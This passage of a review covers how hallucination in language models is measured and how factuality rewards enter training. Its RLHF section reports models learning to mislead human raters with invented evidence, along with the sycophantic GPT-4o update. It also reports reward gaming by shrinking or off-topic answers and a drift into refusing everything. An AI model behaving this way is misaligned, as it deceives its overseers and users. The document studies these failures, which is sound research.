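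4. Decide whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If the rater can't decide, pass the claim to a model that can search the web itself.

A claim that fails either test in step 4 counts as a hallucination, and the score is

hallucination rate = claims that fail / claims checked

In one case, a model wrote that the SimpleQA question set covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it says the answers should not change over time. A rater that checked only whether the paper existed would have accepted the claim.

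### When the AI rater and a person disagree

Fan and colleagues compared three AI raters with the labels that the two students agreed on.

| Who is compared | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's rater and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
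| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

These percentages come from only about 100 claims. HalluHard's lead over SAFE in the last column is therefore about six claims, which could be due to chance. The claims were also all about research papers, so the comparison provides little evidence about law or medicine.

Agreement with people is also different from accuracy, because the people may be wrong. Suppose that a person labels 80 per cent of claims correctly, an AI rater labels 90 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Then

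agreement = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent

Suppose an AI and a person each label the same 100 claims as true or false. The AI labels 90 correctly and the person labels 80 correctly. They disagree on 26 claims, and the AI is right about 18 of those. A developer who treated the person's labels as correct would report that the AI is 74 per cent accurate, 16 points below its true accuracy. An AI that copied all the person's labels, including the mistakes, would score 100 per cent, higher than the 80 per cent a perfect AI would score.

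To find out which of them is more accurate, someone has to examine the disagreements more carefully. In this example, the AI is right in 18 of them and wrong in 8, so it is ten points more accurate. In *NewsBench*, the AI judge had a reasonable case in most of the disagreements that a senior fact-checker reviewed. As with disagreements between people, such a review can't find mistakes that both sides make.

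The rater's mistakes also matter more as models improve. If a share f of a model's claims is false, and the rater misses a share m of the false claims and wrongly rejects a share r of the true ones, then

measured error rate = f × (1 − m) + (1 − f) × r

If a checker misses 20 per cent of false claims (m) and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true ones (r), a model with 5 per cent false claims gets a measured rate of 8.75 per cent, and a model with 1 per cent gets 5.75 per cent. The second model makes a fifth as many errors, but its measured rate is only about a third lower. Fan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a rate of around 1 per cent on LongFact. At that level, a few wrongly rejected claims could account for the entire score.

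### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Even with a perfect rater, a test can reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might score a point. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams for the same reason. They prove that under this kind of scoring, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

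"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine score answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI rater score answers from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

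p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only if it is more confident than the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75 per cent, but this doesn't match its formula.)

Suppose two models have learned the same facts and answer the same 100 questions. Each has fairly high confidence in its answers to 60 of them, and 57 of those answers are right. On the other 40, a guess would be right a quarter of the time. One model guesses on all 40, so it gets 67 questions right and 33 wrong overall. The other answers "I don't know" to those 40, so it gets 57 right and 3 wrong.

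| Threshold | Penalty per error | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 0 | 67 | 57 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 56 | 56 |
| 50% | 1 | 34 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | −32 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | −230 | 30 |

The model that makes 11 times as many errors scores higher on plain accuracy. The two models tie at a threshold of 25 per cent because exactly 25 per cent of the guesses are right.

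A model that knew the threshold could guess when the threshold was low and decline when it was high. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and developers could test for it by asking the same questions with different thresholds. They want the main tests of ability, including coding tests, to include these penalties for wrong answers. Otherwise, they argue, a few separate hallucination tests will have little effect because many other tests will still reward guessing.

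The proof shows which strategy earns the most points, but not how strongly these tests influence the way developers train models. The scoring treats a wrong dose and a wrong publication date as equally bad, and it has no category for a cautious answer that is partly right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but think the option of saying "I don't know" is still an improvement.

### Knowing more or guessing less

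AA-Omniscience already deducts points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, publishes three main figures:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

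hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

The last group includes wrong answers, partly right answers and questions the model declined. The net score is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point, or a threshold of 50 per cent.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. The guessing model in the example has a rate of 100 per cent because it never declines to answer, and it would have the same rate if it got 99 questions right and one wrong. The model that declines has a rate of 7 per cent (3 out of 43).

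Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that omits questions that had become too easy, has the current results. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong and gives a partial answer or none to another 9. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57 per cent.

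Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, so they give wrong answers to at most about 4 questions in 100. But the three best net scores, from 64 to 67, all belong to Fable at different settings. With a hallucination rate of 4 per cent and a net score of 64 or less, Carbon and Argon can have answered at most about 65 per cent of the questions correctly. They therefore make fewer errors than Fable but also give fewer right answers.

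Which is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 2 wrong and declines the other 48. Its hallucination rate is 4 per cent, but its net score is 48, well below Fable's 67. With a threshold of 90 per cent, where each wrong answer loses 9 points, the model would score 32 and Fable −29, though Fable might decline more questions if it were told about the penalty.

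A model with little factual knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate, probably because it declines to answer most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. There is little sign that developers have trained models on the published questions, since scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

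Penalties for errors have also started to appear in more general rankings, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. According to Raschka, who writes about AI models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of Artificial Analysis's overall index, and avoiding hallucination another 5 per cent. With these weights, the model that declines in the example would earn 10.4 points towards the index and the one that guesses would earn 6.7. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work in which an answer gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

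### Does the cited source support the claim?

Unlike AA-Omniscience, which tests a model's recall, *HalluHard* tests longer answers with citations. Its 950 starting questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model, in the role of the user, generates two follow-up questions, and every question includes an instruction to cite sources. The table shows the hallucination rates of two leading models as of February 2026, when the paper appeared.

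| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The average combines two different measures. For programming, Fan and colleagues measure the share of answers that contain at least one invented package or function. For the other subjects, they measure the share of claims that fail verification.

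GPT-5.2 scores higher than Opus on average without web search but lower with it, perhaps partly because of the sources they choose when searching. Claude models cite more encyclopedias, while GPT models cite more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models can't open directly. On research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2's wrong or invented references from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent. But the cited source still failed to support the claim 51.6 per cent of the time, down from 73.8 per cent without search.

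A true claim counts as a failure in these rates if the model cites the wrong source for it, and a model without web search has to cite sources from memory, so the rates don't mean that most of the claims were false. The questions are also much more specialised than ordinary ones. AIgazine reported results from GPT-5.2's system card, OpenAI's published account of the model's tests. On prompts that resemble everyday ChatGPT conversations, 0.8 per cent of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8 per cent of its answers contained a major error. OpenAI's and HalluHard's figures both depend on what people ask and how the rater counts errors, so neither is a general error rate for GPT-5.2.

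Like other tests of attribution, HalluHard can also pass a false claim if the cited source is wrong, as the bixonimania preprints were.

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose with the follow-up questions, a problem that single questions can't reveal. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again in later ones, probably because the model relied on its own earlier mistakes. In programming, the rates fell, as the questions became narrower.

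Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to see when they decline to answer. Models were more likely to admit ignorance about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model has seen just enough about an obscure subject to make a guess seem worthwhile. A test that used only invented subjects would therefore make models look more cautious than they are. Bixonimania was also invented, but by spring 2024 enough traces of it were online for it to resemble an obscure real disease.

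### Facts that change and answers that vary

A test with fixed answers can't show whether a model updates its answers when facts change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, the charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They checked whether each answer was accurate, up to date, balanced and consistent with earlier answers, and whether it made its sources and uncertainty clear.

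Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive subjects. But some gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK. A check against a cited source could miss both mistakes, because an old web page or a page about England may support the answer. With only 22 questions, small differences between chatbots wouldn't mean much, but asking the questions every day shows how much the answers vary.

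*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, measured this kind of variation on a larger scale. It tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, in groups of four similar ones. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt. For every group, they succeeded at least once in four attempts. But they succeeded on all four for an average of only 85.8 per cent of the groups, and the best model did so for 92.4 per cent.

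The drop sounds dramatic, but it is close to what simple probability predicts. If each attempt has an independent 97 per cent chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row is

0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5 per cent

The strict score therefore mostly makes a small error rate easier to see, which is useful for someone who relies on a model repeatedly. A model that gets 97 per cent of facts right would have about a 46 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 questions.

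The exam is a weak measure of factual knowledge, since 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from tasks that involve looking at pictures. The researchers also built each group from a task that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the exam isn't a random sample of simple tasks.

### Combined scores and developers' own tests

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) combines four kinds of factual test: questions about images, questions answered from memory, questions that need a web search, and answers based on a supplied text (The Decoder, *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*). When the suite launched in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8.

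A combined score can hide large differences. If two parts count equally, a model that scores 90 with a supplied text and 50 from memory gets the same total as one that scores 70 on both. Someone who wants summaries of documents should choose the first model, but they couldn't know that from the total.

Developers also choose their own test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. These real errors are worth testing, but they include only the ones users noticed, and few patients would have flagged a confident answer about bixonimania, an invented disease.

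Testing on flagged cases can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one are each wrong on 5 per cent of all questions, and their errors are unrelated. If the test contains only questions that the old model got wrong, the old model will be wrong on all of them and the new one on about 5 per cent, even though they are equally accurate overall. A random sample of conversations would avoid this problem.

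### What the tests leave out

| Test | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Right and wrong answers from memory | Web search and long answers |
| HalluHard | Claims that the cited source doesn't support, and invented code | Whether the source is correct and up to date |
| FACTS | Performance on four kinds of task | In the total, which kind a model is bad at |
| Full Fact's benchmark | Fact-checkers' verdicts on repeated answers | Most specialist subjects |
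| Humanity's First Exam | Simple tasks that a model gets right every time | Obscure facts and long conversations |

Good results in English may not carry over to other languages, where many facts appear on far fewer pages. A test in English also can't detect information that a model withholds only in Simplified Chinese. Artificial Analysis lists a multilingual version of MMLU among its tests, but MMLU is multiple-choice, so it doesn't show how often a model makes false statements when writing its own answers.

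## How do judgements of accuracy become part of training, and do they work?

Developers can train a model on answers that passed a check, show it pairs of answers in which one is more accurate, or score its new answers and reinforce the best. All three methods have made models' statements more accurate in experiments, but part of the gain often comes from models saying less. The methods do little to teach a model facts it hasn't already learned. They also pass on the judges' weaknesses, so a model can learn to convince its judges without becoming more correct.

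### Training on checked answers

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on good answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions. VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, split the answers into claims and looked for evidence on the web. For each question, the team then trained the model on the answer with the highest share of supported claims. On six sets of test questions, that share rose from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

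Answers written by experts can contain facts the model doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such facts on Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, recording its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then trained copies of the model on different kinds of fact and tested them on new questions.

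| Facts used for training | New questions right, training stopped early | New questions right, full training | Right after full training, on questions the original model always got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Only random samples ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never right (unknown) | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

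The model learned unknown facts slowly, so they did little harm if training stopped after five to ten passes. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it now got 44 per cent of the questions wrong that it used to answer reliably. Across different mixtures of facts, accuracy on new questions followed a simple rule:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training examples)

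Learning an unknown fact therefore reduced accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports two findings that may explain this loss. When a model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers it learned for unknown examples. Newly learned names also become more probable in contexts where they don't belong.

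### Why a model's own beliefs can be better training data

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found a similar effect in long answers. Models were more accurate after training on their own writing, errors included, than after training on text from Wikipedia.

The experiment varied the source of the text and the filter that removed doubtful claims. One filter kept claims that the subject's Wikipedia page supported. The other used a probe of the model's internal activity to keep claims that the model appeared to represent as true. Every version contained the same number of claims for each subject, since shorter answers tend to be more accurate. If no claims survived, the training text was a refusal. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, one of three models, writing biographies of people who weren't in the training text.

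| Training text | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia text, only claims the model believes | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, only claims Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, only claims the model believes | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

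This is probably because fine-tuning teaches a habit as well as facts. A model trained on claims it already rates as true learns to stick to information it already has. Training on true but unfamiliar details teaches it to supply such details whether or not it has learned them. The belief filter generally helped most with rarely mentioned subjects, where unfamiliar details are most common, and the claims that only this filter kept were less detailed.

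Training on random claims produced about half of the total gain, so much of the improvement didn't depend on choosing true claims. The best version's answers also contained fewer true claims than the untrained model's, roughly 8 instead of 19, and it refused to write almost three in ten biographies. A reader who wants a full biography might therefore prefer the untrained model, even though it makes more errors.

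The belief filter's advantage over the Wikipedia filter was at most about eight points, and it disappeared when Llama 2 described the plots of books and films. The belief filter also keeps any falsehood that the model treats as true. If a model had learned from the fake preprints that bixonimania was a real eye disease, this training could make it more likely to repeat the claim.

### Training on pairs of answers

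A developer can also use the answers that failed the check, by pairing them with better ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *PretrainRL* also used, does this without a separate reward model. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

P is the probability that the current model gives an answer, P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, and β controls how strongly the comparison with the frozen copy counts. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, P equals P₀, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. With β at 1, the loss falls to about 0.22 if the chosen answer becomes twice as probable and the rejected answer half as probable.

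As with a reward model, accuracy affects training only by determining which of two answers is marked as better, and the model may learn from any other difference between them. For example, accurate answers are often shorter because they leave out false claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore paired answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10 per cent and whose shares of supported claims differed by more than 10 percentage points.

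DPO and the earlier fine-tuning together raised the share of supported claims to 67.8 per cent. However, when GPT-4o compared the resulting model's answers with the original model's for general quality, it preferred the new answers only 37.8 per cent of the time.

### What a factual reward pays for

In GRPO, a common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The definition of the score therefore matters a great deal. The Meta team combined three parts:

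reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that the checker found support for. R is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if not. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

The table applies this formula to four imaginary answers, with both weights at 0.1, and compares the results with those from a reward that only penalises false claims. In this example, only the second answer beats the reference.

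| Answer | 1 if nothing is false, otherwise 0 | Precision: F / (T + 1) | Precision and detail | Precision, detail and relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 20 relevant claims, 19 of them true | 0 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 20 true claims about another subject | 1 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the strict reward in the first column, the safest policy is to say almost nothing. Adding 1 to T makes very short answers less attractive, and rewarding detail makes them even less so, but the answer about another subject still scores highest until the reward also includes relevance.

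The Meta team ran into both problems. A model rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of their model said that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The shortening was milder in their comparison of different rewards, where rewarding precision alone reduced the number of claims per answer from 45.6 to 40.1. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but GPT-4o preferred these answers only 43.5 per cent of the time. Rewarding detail as well raised the share of supported claims to 74.5 per cent but cut the preference rate to 36.9 per cent. With the team's main version, which rewarded precision and relevance, 68.1 per cent of claims were supported, or 29.0 per answer, and the preference rate was 54.4 per cent. Automatic systems produced all these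 figures, and no people checked them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a stricter reward, which gave a point only if every sentence had support. They compared it with a checklist of what a good answer to each question should cover, and with a mixture:

reward = 0.5 × fully supported + 0.4 × checklist coverage + 0.1 × preferred to the original answer

The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model made from Llama and DeepSeek R1.

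| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Mixture | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

The support-only reward also made the model worse at creative writing, which the training was not meant to affect. The mixture improved both support and coverage, though for a smaller Qwen model the share of fully supported answers rose only from 21.4 to 27.3 per cent. AI models wrote the checklists and judged the results, so the scores may reflect what AI judges detect more than what readers need.

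An all-or-nothing reward can work better if it defines errors more narrowly. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of zero if any part contradicted retrieved web pages, and one otherwise. This reduced the rate of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers by 39.3 per cent, while the number of correct claims hardly changed. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent when the reward was based on the share of claims that were supported.

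One probable reason is that this reward allows claims that the web pages don't address, so it puts less pressure on the model to omit everything it can't prove. It also allows invented details, such as the claim that George Harrison wrote a song on a train. The researchers also stopped training if any of the model's other abilities fell by more than 10 per cent, which limited side effects.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

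For short questions, the reward can treat "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two schemes. The first gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, while the second gave 0 for "I don't know". The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, without access to documents.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
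|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| +1 if right, otherwise −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| +1 if right, 0 for "I don't know", −1 if wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The first scheme raised accuracy by about five points but also raised the rate of wrong answers by ten points. The second removed over 60 per cent of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about one point. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because scoring rewards guessing, and here the scoring was part of training.

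If a model has a probability p of being right, and "I don't know" earns a, then answering pays better when

p > (1 + a) / 2

The threshold is 50 per cent when the reward a is 0 and 75 per cent when it is 0.5. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing this reward controls the trade-off, and moderate values reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

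The comparison within groups can upset this balance. If a model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know", the average reward is −0.75, so training favours "I don't know". With three right answers the average is +0.75, and training discourages it. The first case is common for a model that gets most questions wrong, and according to *KARL* (2026), such a model can start to decline everything. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. The *TruthRL* models avoided this with the same three rewards, so the outcome probably depends on how many of the training questions a model can answer.

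### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach a correct final answer through false reasoning. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), rewarding only final answers raised a medical model's score for correctness by 0.60 points but lowered its score for factual support by 0.43. The combined quality score rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so a developer who looked only at the combined score would have missed the decline. Adding a reward for faithfulness to the evidence raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55, with almost no change in correctness.

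Developers can build accuracy checks into training with process rewards, which score individual steps or sentences. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct answer. This is slow because an AI verifier has to check every sentence in the thousands of answers produced during training.

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, replaced the verifier with word counts from Wikipedia. Their method, CorVer, works as follows:

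1. A small model picks out the subject and object of each sentence.
2. A search index counts how often their words occur close together in Wikipedia.
3. The sentence earns −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 for 1 to 4, nothing for 5 to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more.
4. Training combines these scores with rewards for a correct final answer and the right format.

The researchers checked 700 sentences by hand. Of those with a count of zero, 24 per cent were correct, compared with 81 per cent of those with a count of at least 20. The count therefore helps predict whether a sentence is correct, but predictions based on it are often wrong.

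On five sets of questions, CorVer raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 30.3 to 37.7 per cent, compared with 33.5 for the best rival method. It also raised the other five models' scores on all five sets. Without the counts, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 59.6 per cent instead of 66.2. On two Qwen models, training with CorVer took under two hours on average, while the fastest rival method took ten.

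The reasoning improved much less than the answers. In a separate test of Llama 3.2 3B, the share of supported facts in its reasoning rose from 83.7 to 85.0 per cent. CorVer gives a refusal the same penalty as a wrong answer, the scheme that increased guessing in *TruthRL*. Its accuracy scores don't show whether the models gave fewer wrong answers or refused less often.

Like the score for knowledge-dense text, CorVer's count ignores how a sentence relates its terms, so a false statement can be rewarded as much as a true one. In spring 2024, a sentence linking bixonimania to blue light would have had a count of zero and been penalised. A newer copy of Wikipedia includes an article exposing bixonimania as a hoax, and the words in that article would make the same false sentence look better supported.

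### More convincing without being more correct

Human raters can't look everything up either, and a model can learn from the errors they miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported the first direct measurement of this effect under what it presented as ordinary training. It compared people's verdicts with known correct answers before and after the model's reinforcement learning.

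In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, people had ten minutes to judge a computer program. The table shows how their verdicts changed. The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What training rewarded | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
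|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Score from a model of users' general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story | Score from a model of verdicts on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Program | Passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. They had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. A probe that almost perfectly detected deliberately planted deception did no better than chance on these outputs.

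Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models did not receive the stories at all. The model being trained often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

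They repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer Llama model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50 per cent in the original. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the change of model also mattered.

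The original researchers replied that real raters also have limited time and information. That is a fair description of much rating work, but their paper hadn't mentioned these restrictions. The re-run covered one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human test, so it doesn't show how often people would accept wrong answers from the repaired model. Fluri and his colleagues also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

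Both experiments fit the explanation that judges can reward the truth only if they have the evidence, and otherwise reward how convincing an answer sounds. This agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that quoted evidence helped inexperienced raters more than an AI's verdict did.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar conflict between approval and quality reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

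OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked useful when tested separately.

OpenAI's usual tests didn't stop the release. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. That approval was weak evidence that the model was sound, because ratings from the same kind of users had helped cause the problem.

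OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to expert testers, and to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a release even when user trials look good. The case is good evidence that rewarding a model for winning approval can distort its behaviour, but OpenAI didn't report whether the updated model made more factual errors.

### Who does what now

Filtering and ratings solve different problems. Filtering before training can remove a dangerous subject, and it changes how often a fact or myth appears in the data. Ratings afterwards can train a model to use the information it has learned and to acknowledge when it lacks an answer. Their effects partly overlap. For instance, ordinary instruction tuning weakened planted opinions in small models, and adding documents about well-behaved AI to pre-training improved later behaviour.

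Ratings seem unable to fill large gaps in a model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues had their models write biographies from memory, and almost every answer contained at least one unsupported sentence, whichever reward was used in training. They attribute this to the models' limited knowledge of the people. A developer has to teach the model those facts through its training text, for example by rewriting documents in many forms, or let the model look them up.

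AI raters do most of the repetitive judging in these experiments, largely because people are too slow and expensive. The Meta training run scored four answers to each of about 4,000 questions. Human fact-checking cost $4 per answer in *FActScore*. Checking these 16,000 answers that way would have cost about $64,000 and taken roughly 2,700 to 4,300 hours. The automatic checker took less than five seconds per answer.

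Language models now also do work that involves more judgement. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the checklists for Wang and colleagues. Reflection used language models to label web pages and judge rewritten documents for its 2026 model Beam.

People still decide what the AI should reward. At OpenAI, they write the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and some of the example answers for fine-tuning. In 2025 the company listed correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' approval among its reward signals, but it didn't give their weights, so outsiders can't tell how heavily a false statement is penalised in training.

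People also check the AI raters. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about long records of users' behaviour. An AI reward model compared its answers with the full records and penalised inventions, omissions, wrong dates and faulty reasoning. According to a separate AI judge, this training reduced the share of answers with invented content from 33.5 to 4.5 per cent. The developers compared AI judges with people and found agreement of 0.72 to 0.91 after correcting for chance. That is high compared with the agreement in most human fact-checking, probably because the judge had the full record to check against.

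Gold labels come mainly from people too. Reflection's staff labelled web pages by hand, and the CorVer team labelled sentences to test how useful its word counts were. For the tests in its 2026 GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged errors. These human samples are tiny compared with the number of AI verdicts that depend on them. One mistaken rule in an AI rater can affect every answer it scores, and people will notice only if their sample includes that kind of mistake.
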